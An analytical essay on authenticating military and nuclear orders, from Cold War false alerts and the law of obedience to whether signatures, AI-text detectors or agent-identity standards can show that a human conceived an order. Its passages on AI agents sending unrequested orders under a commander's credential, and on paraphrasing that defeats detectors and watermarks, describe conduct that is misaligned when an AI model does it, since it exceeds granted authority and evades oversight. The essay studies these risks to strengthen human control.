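Strategic Command also measures how reliably crews respond, defined as the probability that they will receive a valid message and "perform all necessary actions to commit a nuclear weapon when directed" (quoted in Hayes 2026, *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01*). A crew that launched on an unlawful order with valid codes would count as a success by that measure.

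### Major Hering's question

In 1973, Harold Hering, an Air Force major who had rescued downed pilots in Vietnam, was training to become a missile launch officer when he asked his instructor how he could know that a launch order "came from a sane president", according to Bunk's *What if the President Ordering a Nuclear Attack isn't Sane?*. President Nixon was then seriously depressed about the Watergate scandal. Hering later said he had assumed there were checks to stop one man from ordering a launch on a whim.

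The Air Force took Hering out of the course. It held that a launch officer did not need to know whether the order was lawful. Hering answered that he did, because he was a human being. A board of inquiry recommended his discharge for failing to show the leadership qualities it expected. He appealed for two years and eventually had to leave the service, as Slate's *An Unsung Hero of the Nuclear Age* (2011) recounts.

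The Air Force had a practical argument. An officer underground cannot examine the President, and deterrence depends on the enemy believing that crews will launch. If each officer wanted proof of the President's sanity, an enemy might hope that no retaliatory strike would come. But Hering had found a real gap, because the law required him to refuse an unlawful order and the procedure gave him almost no way to recognize one. The codes on his card would match even if the President was drunk or deluded.

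Worried about Nixon, Secretary of Defense James Schlesinger told military officials in 1974 to come to him or Secretary of State Henry Kissinger if Nixon gave them a launch order. Around the end of President Trump's first term, General Mark Milley, then Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, asked officers in the nuclear command system to call him about any launch order. Knight-Boyle points out that subordinates would not have been obligated to follow either instruction. Milley told Congress that he was in the "chain of communication" for a launch order but not in the chain of command.

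### What a former commander told the Senate

The Senate Foreign Relations Committee held a hearing on the authority to order nuclear strikes on November 14, 2017. According to the printed record, *Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2019), chairman Bob Corker said that neither chamber's foreign relations committee had held a hearing on the subject since 1976. The main witness on refusing orders was Robert Kehler, a retired general who led Strategic Command from 2011 to 2013.

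Kehler said that a nuclear order has to meet the same legal tests as any other use of force. The strike must be necessary for a military purpose, it must distinguish military targets from civilians, and the expected harm to civilians must not be excessive compared with the military advantage. Kehler told Senator Ben Cardin that, as commander, he could have disobeyed the President if a first strike failed the last of these tests, proportionality.

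Senator Ron Johnson asked Kehler about an order that had skipped the usual consultation. Kehler did not call such an order illegal, but said he would have replied that he had a question and was "not ready to proceed". When Johnson asked what would happen then, Kehler said he did not know exactly, because nobody had ever been in that position. He also agreed that the President has almost absolute authority when an attack is imminent. With warning of an attack under way, commanders would work from options that lawyers had already reviewed.

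Kehler's answer applies to the commander, who would have the warning data and could talk to the President. His written testimony, *Statement of General C. Robert Kehler* (2017), explains that he and other senior leaders had to resolve legal concerns "on behalf of the men and women in the nuclear operating forces". Peter Feaver, a political scientist at Duke University, told the same hearing that people in the system presume an order arriving through the chain of command is legal. Hering would therefore have got a better answer in 2017 than in 1973, but he would still have had to trust somebody above him.

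Even the most senior commanders may be unlikely to refuse an order outright. The Congressional Research Service expects legal doubts to lead to consultations and changes in the order more often than to a refusal. General John Hyten, who led Strategic Command in 2017, described much the same process at a conference in Halifax a few days after the hearing. He said that if an order was illegal, he would tell the President so, the President would ask what would be legal, and they would work out other options. These accounts of what officers expect to do are sincere and informed, but nobody has tested them.

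In *Who Can Start Nuclear War?*, a Council on Foreign Relations analysis, Dumbacher observes that past reforms aimed to stop rogue commanders and accidental launches, while current proposals aim to stop an unwise first strike. Better codes help only with the problems that past reforms targeted. Congress has also passed legislation to keep humans in control of nuclear decisions when AI is involved.

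### The emergency alert of February 20, 1971

In 1971, any nationwide emergency broadcast in the United States would have started with a code word, which changed daily. The National Warning Center, inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado, could send a message by teletype (a remotely operated typewriter) to radio and television stations, which would stop their programs so that the President could speak. Flawn Williams, who worked at a Chicago television station, recalled in an account for the Goethe-Institut that stations kept the words in a sealed red envelope, with one word to start an alert and another to end it.

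The center also sent a test every Saturday morning. On February 20 the operator, W. S. Eberhart, had three punched tapes in front of him, one for the test and two for real emergencies. The encyclopedia article *Emergency Broadcast System* lists what happened next, in Eastern time.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 9:33 | Eberhart sends a tape for a real emergency, with the code word "hatefulness" |
| 9:59 | The center sends a cancellation, but repeats "hatefulness" instead of using the word that ends an alert |
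| 10:13 | The center sends a cancellation with the correct word |

The first message announced an emergency "directed by the President" and told stations to stop normal broadcasting immediately, according to Blakemore's retelling for History.com. It went to 5,000 radio and 800 television stations, according to *On This Date in 1971 America Braced for a Nuclear Attack*, a Daily Kos blog post and so a weaker source. Anyone who opened the envelope found that the authentication word was correct.

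The message was false, but the center had sent it with the genuine code word for that day. The word was evidence only that the message came from the center. The President had directed nothing, and stations had no separate evidence from the White House.

The cancellations, by contrast, were true but failed the check. One had no code word and another had the wrong one, and the center made six faulty attempts before it got the message right. A station that followed its instructions exactly would have broadcast a false alert and then rejected true corrections for 40 minutes.

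By one estimate, only about 20% of the stations that received the alert followed the procedure completely. Many ignored it because it arrived at the usual test time. Others could not find their instructions, and several went off the air. WTIC, a station in Connecticut, verified that the alert was an error and kept to its normal programming, according to the WTIC Alumni Site. Listeners in North Dakota feared for 18 minutes that a nuclear attack might be imminent (Hoffbeck, 2020).

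The alert's timing was strong evidence of a mistake, so ignoring it was less careless than it sounds. A week has 10,080 minutes, so a real emergency that could begin at any moment would fall in the ten-minute period of the weekly test about one time in a thousand, while a mistake by someone sending the test would nearly always fall in it. The code word, by contrast, fitted a real emergency and a wrong tape equally well. Relying on timing alone would still be dangerous, because an enemy who knew the schedule could attack during a test. Checking with the warning center or another news organization was safer.

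Nixon ordered an investigation, and the investigators told the center to keep the emergency tape in a desk drawer five feet from the transmitter instead of next to the test tape. This was sensible, since a longer or more secret code word would have gone out on the wrong tape just as easily.

### The Hawaii missile alert of January 13, 2018

Hawaii's false alert of 2018 was a different kind of error because the man who sent it meant to send it. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US broadcasting, published a report on it in April 2018. Bruce Oliveira, a retired brigadier general, investigated it for the state. Their main findings follow, with times in Hawaii time.

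| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 8:05 | A night-shift supervisor at the state's emergency agency begins an unannounced drill as the day shift takes over |
| 8:07 | A day-shift warning officer sends a real missile alert to phones and broadcasters |
| About 8:10 | State officials confirm with US Pacific Command that there has been no launch |
| About 8:13 | The agency cancels the alert, which stops further transmission but does not tell people who have already received it |
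| 8:20 | The agency announces on social media that there is no threat |
| 8:45 | A correction reaches mobile phones, 38 minutes after the alert |

The supervisor had pretended to be calling from Pacific Command, the military headquarters for the region. The recording he played began and ended with "exercise" repeated three times, but it also included the sentence "This is not a drill", which was not in the drill's script. The officer who sent the alert said in a written statement that he heard that sentence but not the word "exercise". His colleagues understood that it was a drill.

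Officials first said that an employee had pushed the wrong button, an explanation Knight-Boyle repeats from press reports of the day. Investigators found that he had chosen the live alert because he believed a missile was coming. He confirmed the choice when the software prompted him. The state's inquiry also found that he had confused drills with real events at least twice before. The agency dismissed him, and he later told reporters that he had been certain the attack was real.

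An identity check would not have stopped the employee who sent the alert, because he was on duty, had valid access to the system, and was responsible for sending such alerts. The federal network that passes alerts to phones checks that each one comes from an authorized agency, and this one did. An authorized person had also approved the text, so checking for that approval would not have stopped the alert either.

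His colleagues and Pacific Command identified the error within minutes. If the day shift had called Pacific Command back before the alert went out, it would have learned that the command had not called. The agency's later rule that two officers must approve an alert would probably have helped too, because his colleagues had heard the word "exercise".

The military's warning system has a stronger safeguard because the Department of Defense compares two independent sources that work on different physical principles, such as radar and infrared satellites, before it assesses an attack. One false telephone call should not affect both. Hawaii's officer acted on one call, and people who received the alert had only that message until they heard from somebody else.

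The correction took so long partly because the agency had a ready-made message for an incoming missile but none for a false alarm. Staff had to write one and consult federal officials about how to send it. In 1971 the center had a procedure for cancelling an alert but carried it out incorrectly. In both cases, the public waited about 40 minutes for a proper correction, although officials could have checked the alert within a few minutes.

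### The disputed launch order on Okinawa

In October 2015 Aaron Tovish published an account in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* of a false nuclear launch order during the Cuban missile crisis. It came from John Bordne, who had been a young airman in a US unit that operated nuclear-armed Mace cruise missiles on Okinawa, the Japanese island that the United States then governed. Bordne described the early hours of October 28, 1962.

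1. A routine radio transmission from the operations center ended, as usual, with a string of code. This time the first part matched the crew's own code, which normally did not happen, and so did the second.
2. Captain William Bassett, the launch officer, opened a sealed pouch, found that the last part matched too, and read an order to launch the crew's four missiles.
3. Bassett noticed that the forces were at DEFCON 2, the second-highest of five levels of alert, although a launch should have required DEFCON 1. Three of the four targets were also outside the Soviet Union, which made no sense to the crew.
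4. He asked the center to repeat the message, on the pretext of poor reception. The same codes arrived again.
5. Another launch officer wanted to go ahead. Bassett sent two armed airmen to stop him.
6. Bassett then telephoned the center and asked it either to raise the alert level or to order the crews to stand down. The order to stand down followed.

According to Bordne, the major who had sent the message later faced a court-martial. His account does not explain why the major sent it.

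Bassett died in 2011 and cannot confirm the account. Masakatsu Ota, a journalist at the Japanese news agency Kyodo, interviewed Bordne. Another veteran who had served on Okinawa supported the account anonymously. In December 2015 *Stars and Stripes*, a newspaper for the US armed forces, reported that other former members of the missile units denied that the incident had happened. No public document confirms the launch order, the order to stand down or the court-martial.

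The story is unproven, so it would be wrong to cite it as an established near-launch. Secrecy could explain some of the missing paperwork, but an incident involving several crews and a major's trial should have left more witnesses, and the unit's other veterans are well placed to know whether it happened.

If Bordne is right, the codes passed at every stage because a genuine operations center had sent them. Asking the center to repeat the order could not help, since it would send the same message again. Bassett became suspicious because the order did not fit the alert level or the expected targets, both of which he knew from sources other than the order's codes. His last call helped because it made the center choose between two consistent positions, so someone there had to think about what it had sent.

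### The law on obeying an order

US service members are subject to the Uniform Code of Military Justice, the criminal law of the armed forces. The Manual for Courts-Martial, which the President issues, explains how to apply it. An officer's order is lawful only if the officer has authority to give it, which can come from law, regulation, the custom of the service or another order. The order must also relate to military duty and tell the recipient to do, or stop doing, something specific.

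The manual lets a court infer that an order to perform a military duty is lawful, and a subordinate who disobeys does so at his own peril. The inference does not cover a "patently illegal" order, such as one to commit a crime. A military judge decides whether the order was lawful, usually long after the subordinate had to decide whether to obey it. Personal conscience is no excuse for disobeying an otherwise lawful order. According to Knight-Boyle, the maximum penalty for disobedience is five years' confinement in peacetime and death in wartime.

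Obeying an order can also be a crime. Under the manual, superior orders are a defense unless the accused knew that they were unlawful, or a person of "ordinary sense and understanding" would have known. In 1971, a court-martial convicted Lieutenant William Calley of murdering at least 22 civilians at My Lai in Vietnam. Calley said that his captain had ordered the killings. An appeals court upheld the conviction in 1973. Allies that belong to the International Criminal Court, including Britain, Canada and Australia, have a similar limit, because the court's statute rules out the defense when an order was manifestly unlawful.

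For the company near the bridge, the rules would work out roughly like this.

| Order | The company commander's position |
|---|---|
| Move to the bridge at 0415, which seems a foolish time | He must obey, though he can say why he thinks it is foolish |
| Shoot the prisoners | He must refuse |
| Fire on a building that may be full of civilians | He should ask what the battalion knows, because the answer may decide whether the order is lawful |
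| Move, on the word of a neighbouring battalion's officer | He should refer it to his own battalion, unless that officer has been given authority over him |

In the third and hardest case, which is close to Hering's, an order can look lawful or unlawful depending on facts that the recipient does not have. The Department of Defense's Law of War Manual advises service members to take legal questions through appropriate channels, and Kehler told the Senate that they are bound to question illegal orders before refusing them. Asking a question is not in itself disobedience, but the Manual for Courts-Martial requires immediate compliance unless the order indicates otherwise, so a commander who keeps asking questions while his company sits still will eventually be disobeying.

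To convict someone of wilfully disobeying a superior officer, the prosecution must prove that the accused knew a superior officer had given the order. A company commander who honestly believed that an impostor was on the radio would lack that knowledge. He could still face a charge of neglecting his duty if he had made no effort to find out.

None of these rules depends on who composed the order. Under the manual, the officer who issues an order must have the authority to do so, but the drafter needs none. The order can also take any form and reach the recipient by any means, as long as he can understand it. A colonel's order would therefore bind the company even if he had taken the plan from a computer program.

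If a program sent an order that no officer had decided to give, the order would in principle bind nobody, because no one with authority would have issued it. But a company that received it through the usual channel with valid codes would infer that it was lawful, and the law would encourage that inference.

The directive for the atomic bombing of Japan was also written by one person and authorized by others. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project that built the bomb, drafted it in July 1945. Secretary of War Henry Stimson and the Army's chief of staff, George Marshall, approved it, and Marshall's deputy sent it to General Carl Spaatz, who commanded the bombers, as Knight-Boyle reconstructs from the documents. The text included a statement that Stimson and Marshall had approved it, but did not mention that Groves had written it.

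## Why authentication cannot show who conceived an order

General Spaatz could have checked every signature on the directive for the atomic bombing without learning that Groves had written it. Authentication would likewise not reveal that an AI system had conceived an order, even with a stronger code or a longer key.

### Same inputs, same answer

Every check on an order takes certain inputs and returns yes or no. A digital signature check uses the text, the signature and the public key that matches the signer's private key. A code table check uses the challenge, the reply and the recipient's copy of the table, but not the text of the order.

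1. The answer depends only on the inputs.
2. The way in which someone arrived at the order is not an input.
3. If two histories of an order end in the same text, the same code and the same secret, the check must return the same answer for both.

In the earlier example of a digital signature, the commander's key turned the digest 65 into the signature 588. Whether the commander worked out the plan on a map or pasted it from a chatbot, the key produces 588 and the company's computer gets 65 back. Some signature methods mix in a random number, so signing the same text twice gives two different valid signatures, but that number does not depend on who wrote the text.

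If the company commander believes that a program conceives 30% of his battalion's orders, he should still see a 30% chance that a program conceived an order that arrives with a valid signature, because the battalion's orders have valid signatures whoever conceived them. A 7,680-bit key would not change that estimate. The signature should only make him think it less likely that an outsider forged the order.

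None of this is specific to AI, since a signature has never shown whether the colonel or a captain chose the road to the bridge. The argument applies only where an order's possible histories give the check the same inputs. If a program's orders arrived under a different key, or with an extra record attached, a check could distinguish them from an officer's.

### One order, four histories

Suppose the company receives "Move to the bridge at 0415" as a signed message from its battalion, and a battalion radio operator also reads it over the net. The order could have come about in at least four ways.

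1. The battalion commander works out the plan and writes the order himself.
2. A planning program proposes the plan and writes the text. The commander compares it with the map for half an hour and approves it.
3. The program does the same, but the commander signs the text without reading it.
4. An AI agent with access to the commander's account writes the order and sends it. The commander knows nothing about it.

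The results for an agent depend on whether it uses the commander's credential (his account or key) or its own.

| Check | Commander writes it | Commander studies and approves it | Commander signs it unread | Agent sends it with his credential | Agent sends it with its own credential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code table or secure net | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Read-back | Matches | Matches | Matches | Matches | Matches |
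| Digital signature | Valid, his | Valid, his | Valid, his | Valid, his | Valid, but a program's |
| Log of the message system | His account | His account | His account | His account | A program's account |
| Asking the duty officer "did you send this?" | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if he relies on the log | Yes, but the log shows a program |
| Asking the commander "did you approve this text?" | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |

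The top two rows never vary because the battalion's radio operator holds the code table and checks the company's read-back against whatever message the system delivers.

If an agent uses the commander's credential to send an order, the company has to reach the commander himself to discover this. If the agent uses its own credential, the company's computer can detect the agent without a telephone call, provided that the software checks for certificates issued to programs.

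No check in the table separates the three cases in which the commander signed. Asking him what time he told the company to move would not reliably separate them either. A commander who signed without reading might need to look it up, but so might one who studied the plan six hours earlier and has issued five orders since.

### Agents that act as their users

Some software agents open files and send messages from the account of the person they serve. In FedScoop's *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI*, Duncan Greatwood, who runs the security company Xage, explains that a log may then show that an employee's account entered a system, but not whether the employee did it, an agent did it for the employee, or the agent took an unexpected route to finish its task. Greatwood's company sells security controls, so he has an interest in the problem looking serious, but he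 is right that a log recording only account names cannot distinguish these cases.

A battalion commander might tell an agent to send routine movement orders while he sleeps, and the agent might also send an order he never asked for. Both orders would leave the same entry in the log, although nobody with authority had decided on the second. In 2026 AI agents reached real organizations' systems without authorization, so a force cannot assume that an agent will stay within the access its user intended.

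Signing with a card gives some protection, although the Sykipot malware showed that a program can use an inserted card. A message system that requires only a login gives less, because an agent could work inside a session the commander opened in the morning.

Greatwood proposes giving every agent its own identity. He reports that NIST argued in August for a stronger identity foundation for agents, and that in September its cybersecurity center outlined a project to show how organizations can identify, authenticate and authorize them. Separate identities would help a recipient find out who sent an order, but they would reveal much less about who conceived it. A staff officer can copy an agent's plan into a message and sign it with his own card, so that only the officer's name appears. A commander can also dictate his own plan to an agent, which sends it under the agent's name.

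### Whether the wording gives the author away

The text itself is an input to some checks, and AI systems often write differently from people. A company could therefore run its orders through a detector, a program that scores a text for signs of AI authorship. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, proved a limit on how well any such detector can work:

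AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen AI text a higher score than a randomly chosen human text, with ties counting as half. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing has 0.5.

Total variation distance (TV) measures how much AI and human authors differ in the texts they produce. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023), a survey, gives the standard definition. For any set of texts, there is a probability that an AI text falls into the set and a probability that a human text does. TV is the largest difference between these two probabilities across all sets. It is 0 if AI and human authors produce each text equally often, and 1 if they never produce the same text.

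Suppose officers write "Move to bridge at 0415" 60% of the time and "Move to the bridge at 0415" 40% of the time, while a program does the reverse. The TV is then 0.2, so no detector can have an AUROC above 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68. The best detector for this example scores any order containing "the" as more likely to be AI, and its AUROC is only 0.60. Other pairs of writers with a TV of 0.2 could be somewhat easier to separate, but the limit of 0.68 would still apply.

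The bound follows from the definition of TV. If a detector wrongly flags some share of human texts, the share of AI texts it flags can be higher by at most TV. Adding up this ceiling over every possible setting of the detector gives the formula.

| TV | Highest possible AUROC | Most AI texts a detector can catch if it flags 1% of human texts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1% |
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 21% |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 51% |
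| 0.9 | 0.995 | 91% |

*On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) replied that detection becomes possible with enough samples, as long as the two authors differ at all. In the example, TV rises from 0.2 to 0.47 with ten orders from the same author, and to 0.96 with a hundred. This would help an inspector who wanted to know whether one author, human or program, had written a year's orders. But a company has to judge a single order, and its next order may have a different author.

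### How well detectors work in 2026

Sadasivan and colleagues expected detection to become harder as models improved, because better models would imitate people more closely. Their evidence came from artificial data and from GPT-2, an early language model. So far, however, detection has become easier for ordinary prose of some length. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, gave general-purpose AI models a text and asked who had written the prose and who had come up with the ideas. On one sample of documents, GPT-4o, a 2024 model, got both answers right 27% of the time. GPT-5.2, from December 2025, got both right 59% of the time, and Claude Fable 5.2, from November 2026, did so 91% of the time.

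On a larger collection of about 36,000 documents, Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of the fully AI-written texts and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 English texts by people. Pangram, a commercial detector, did about as well. By the definition of TV, these results require a TV of about 0.97 or more between the AI and human texts in that collection.

The results for ideas matter more here. Desai and colleagues define a document's ideas as what its author decided to say, as opposed to the words. That distinction is close to the one between conceiving an order and drafting it. IdeaLens, in the last row of this table, is a detector trained to judge ideas.

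| Share of correct answers about who had the ideas | Person's ideas and prose (229 texts) | AI's ideas, person's prose (50) | AI's ideas and prose (287) | Person's ideas, AI's prose (294) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 100% | 98% | 89% | 99% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 100% | 72% | 91% | 97% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 100% | 64% | 89% | 96% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 30% | 91% | 98% |
| IdeaLens | 100% | 68% | 84% | 93% |

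The column for an AI's ideas in a person's prose covers the case most like a staff officer writing up a program's plan in his own words. Results there range from 30% to 98% on 50 texts, all of them stories that people wrote from a model's ideas. Fable's score would seriously challenge the view that rewriting hides the origin of a plan if it held up on other kinds of writing, but 50 stories are too few to establish that.

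Other tests from 2026 mostly favour detectors. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), Pangram and its competitor GPTZero classified all 200 human and 200 AI texts correctly, although a detector with a true error rate of about 1.5% could also make no errors in 200 texts. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found that both detectors rarely flagged essays from before the release of ChatGPT. It gives no rate for the AI essays they missed, because nobody knew which later applicants had used AI. A force auditing its own orders would have the same problem unless it separately recorded who wrote them. *'Your AI Text is not Mine'* (2026) warns that a detector tuned to common benchmarks may fail in settings its designers did not anticipate, and reports high false-alarm rates even for Pangram under some definitions of AI text.

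### Why short orders are harder

The documents in Desai and colleagues' study include essays, news, fiction, peer reviews and academic writing, and average 751 words, while an order such as "Move to the bridge at 0415" has six. In a related test, Fable tried to name the human author of a story and succeeded with 43% of stories longer than 4,000 words but only 14% of those under 500. Naming an author is a different and harder task than detecting AI writing, but Desai and colleagues note that shorter texts are harder for AI detectors too.

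Orders also lack most of the features the models relied on. According to Desai and colleagues, hedged claims pointed to AI prose, an explicit moral pointed to AI ideas, and precise factual and technical detail pointed to human ideas. An order has no moral, should have no hedges, and consists almost entirely of precise detail, such as grid references and times. A detector using the same cues would probably lean toward "human" whoever had conceived the order. The models also recognized particular AI companies' writing partly by punctuation, such as spaces around dashes, which is lost when an operator reads the order over the radio.

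Rewriting makes detection harder still. Sadasivan and colleagues used software to paraphrase passages of about 300 tokens (words or parts of words) several times. The passages contained a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that a developer builds into a model's choice of words. Paraphrasing cut the share of passages that a detector caught from 99.3% to 9.7%. Detectors have improved since 2023, but every headquarters routinely rewrites the orders it passes down.

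False alarms would also be a practical problem. Among news articles published after the models' release, the models flagged between 0.5% and 5% of those that Pangram classed as human. AI may have written some of the flagged articles. But if 5% of human orders were flagged, a battalion that sent ten of them a night would have one flagged every other night on average, and the company receiving it would have to decide whether to delay acting on it.

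A long operation order with annexes gives AI-detection software much more text to analyze, and the software might well recognize AI drafting in it. But that would not show who decided on the plan.

### Signing without checking

Courts provide the best public evidence that authorized people sign AI-generated text they have not checked. In US federal courts, a lawyer's signature on a filing certifies that he has made a reasonable inquiry into the law it cites. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the best-known case, two lawyers filed a brief in New York with at least six court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. When the court asked about the decisions, the lawyers supplied copies that ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023 the judge fined them and their firm $5,000, in part for failing in their role as gatekeepers, according to *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database by the researcher Damien Charlotin.

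By November 2026, Charlotin had found 2,334 cases with such invented material (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Most involve people who represented themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*).

Some cases are closer to a military order because the person who signs decides the outcome. In April 2026 a Quebec court annulled an arbitrator's award because it relied on authorities that did not exist. In May the Supreme Court of Georgia vacated a trial court's order in a case where Charlotin lists both the prosecutor and the judge as having used AI. Someone with full authority had issued each decision, and nothing in its form showed that anything was wrong.

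Charlotin's numbers are counts, not a rate. They cover cases in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, plus a few in which AI use was only alleged. He leaves out filings in which the AI's work was accurate or nobody noticed the error, and he does not think there are that many cases, all things considered. The quarterly count fell from 462 at the start of 2026 to 435 and then 376.

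Charlotin largely credits better AI models and tools for the decline. If he is right, the programs are making fewer mistakes, and the decline doesn't mean that lawyers have started checking more carefully.

An invented case is also unusually easy to expose, because anyone can look it up and the opposing lawyer has a strong incentive to do so. Hicks notes that AI-written briefs also concede points unnecessarily or drop strong arguments, and that these errors can look like ordinary legal writing. A poorly chosen hour for an attack is an error of this kind, but a company commander has no index to check it against and no opponent who will point it out beforehand.

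### Whether approval is enough

Many officials and lawyers would say that the origin of an order does not matter once a commander has approved it. Lyngaas (2026) reports in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Senate Armed Services Committee in spring 2026 that "humans make decisions" and that AI does not make lethal ones. Lyngaas also reports that the law makes commanders responsible for lethal targeting decisions and their consequences, but does not explicitly limit where in the process a force may use AI.

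The test in the law on obeying orders is whether the issuing officer had authority, not who had the idea, and it is the same for a program's plan as for a staff's. A program may propose a better route than a tired captain would. If soldiers could refuse an order because software had helped plan it, any unit that did not want to move would have an excuse.

Critics reply that approval is no safeguard if the person approving has no time to judge. Witnesses told a congressional hearing on September 16, 2026, that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions that AI supports (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, lists five witnesses, including officials of Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch, which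 campaign on the subject, and researchers from the Carnegie Endowment and the University of Massachusetts Boston.

Speed is central to their case. Lyngaas reports that AI tools sifted data to flag possible targets in the Iran war far faster than people could, and quotes a former military lawyer who compares the Pentagon's approach to sprinting with scissors. If a program offered a commander 60 targets an hour, he would have one minute for each, including the time to read the program's reasons. Some congressional Democrats have asked whether AI was partly at fault for a US strike that hit an Iranian elementary school in February. Iranian state media reported that at least 168 children were killed there.

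Both views can be right, because responsibility and control differ. The law can hold a commander responsible for an order he never read, but this makes the order safer only if the prospect of punishment makes him read it. The court cases suggest this effect has limits. Judges have been fining lawyers since *Mata* in 2023, yet there were still hundreds of new cases in each of the first three quarters of 2026.

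This may be a reason to demand careful approval whoever conceived the plan, since a captain's plan that nobody has read is also dangerous. But the origin still matters because the same planning program may advise dozens of headquarters. A flaw in it could appear in all their orders at once, while a captain's bad judgment affects one battalion.

The company cannot tell from a signed order whether the battalion commander spent half an hour on the plan or no time at all. Any evidence of that, such as how long he had the file open, what he changed and which proposals he rejected, stays at the battalion.

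## Adding evidence that a human decided

A battalion could send some of the evidence that a human decided with the order, or store it where an inspector can find it later. Most of the tools come from civilian computing, and US standards officials worked on several of them in 2026. Each would give a recipient or an inspector something the existing checks lack, but a careless headquarters could still meet the requirements of every tool with a plan that no human conceived.

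### Separate identities for AI agents

If an agent has its own key, its actions can be told apart in the logs from those of the commander it works for. It is harder to decide how to handle actions the agent takes on the commander's behalf. Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, answers this in Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (2026). The agent keeps its own identity, each request also carries the identity of the person who asked, and the agent can do only what both have permission to do. If the commander may release orders but the agent may only draft them, the agent cannot release an order even when working for the commander.

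Adding evidence that a human decided makes it harder for an agent to send an order that nobody asked for, although an officer can still sign an agent's plan as his own.

NIST began its project on agent identity in February 2026 with a concept paper that consists largely of questions, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked how an agent could prove its authority for a particular action, how to bind its identity to that of the human who must approve, and how to keep tamper-proof logs of its actions and intent. They also proposed tracking where its prompts and input data came from. They left agents from untrusted outside sources for later.

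NIST's *Back to the Future* reported in August that people commonly give agents their own credentials, which undermines non-repudiation. It argued that every agent needs its own identifier, credentials and permissions, bound to the user or system that operates it. It drew on emailed responses, which numbered about 650 according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*.

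Booth and three colleagues followed on October 27 with ten design principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026), which Biometric Update summarizes in *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. Each agent should have an accountable identity, distinct from those of the people it works for and traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and humans should get involved when the stakes rise. The system should separate what an agent may do from what it decides to try, and record the agent's actions in a log it cannot alter.

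NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not yet fully meet every tenet, and its August post identifies some of the gaps. Public-facing services may struggle to tell an agent from a human if the user has shared credentials with the agent. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops login standards, is still in the early phases of work on authenticators for agents. There may be no standard for how often a program should ask a person for approval.

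US defense and intelligence bodies have adopted less than they have called for. The Department of Defense already issues certificates to programs, but its certificate policy does not require a planning agent to sign its drafts. In August Doug Cossa, chief information officer of the intelligence community, said the government had no unified system across agencies for establishing an agent's identity. His office planned to start pilots in the fall, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026). In October NSA, NIST and the cybersecurity agency CISA published ten practices for incidents in which agents exceed their instructions. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes the practices as voluntary and aimed mainly at organizations that train or evaluate agents.

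An agent's identity can also become misleading. Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents* reports that the Kantara Initiative, an industry group, warns of "identity drift", in which an agent's capabilities change while its trust level stays the same. A Defense Department certificate for a program can last three years, and a developer might replace the model behind it several times in that period without the name on the certificate changing.

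### A touch or a fingerprint

A signing device can require a person to touch it before it signs. The best-known standard for this is Web Authentication, or WebAuthn, which the World Wide Web Consortium publishes for logging in to websites. Passkeys, which many people now use instead of passwords, rely on it. The data the device signs includes one byte of yes-or-no flags, four of which matter here.

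| Flag | Value in the byte | What it means when set |
|---|---|---|
| User present | 1 | Somebody made a simple gesture, such as touching the device |
| User verified | 4 | The device checked a PIN, a fingerprint or a face |
| Backup eligible | 8 | The owner may copy the key to other devices |
| Backup state | 16 | A copy of the key currently exists |

A flags value of 1 means only that someone touched the device. A value of 5 means that the device also verified the user and that the key cannot leave it. A value of 29 means that all four flags are set, as is typical of a passkey that a phone shares with its owner's other devices. The signature covers the flags, so changing them in transit would invalidate it.

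WebAuthn normally signs a random challenge from a website. For orders, the battalion's message system could build the challenge from the order's digest and a random number, so that each touch would apply to only one text. The company's computer could then reject any order whose flags did not add up to 5.

Requiring the user to press a physical button would have hampered malware like Sykipot, which needed only the PIN and an inserted card, because software cannot press the button itself. Malware can still wait until the commander expects to press it and substitute a different order, since most such devices have no screen to show what is being approved. An early version of WebAuthn included an optional feature for showing the user text to approve, but browser makers largely ignored it and the next version dropped it.

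The flags are also only as trustworthy as the device that sets them. A program that imitates a signing device can report a touch that never happened, so the recipient needs proof of the device's make and model. Some devices supply this in a certificate from the manufacturer. Dominic Forrest, chief technology officer of the identity company iProov, said at an October conference that a passkey alone cannot show whether a human or an agent gave the authorization. That is fair for keys stored in software an agent can operate, but too strong for a hardware key that requires a touch and can prove its model.

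Forrest has a product to promote, his company's open-source software called the Human Approval and Presence Specification. It relies on evidence that an agent cannot supply, such as a live face. A face check is stronger evidence that a person was there, but it would be awkward in a dark command post where people may be wearing masks.

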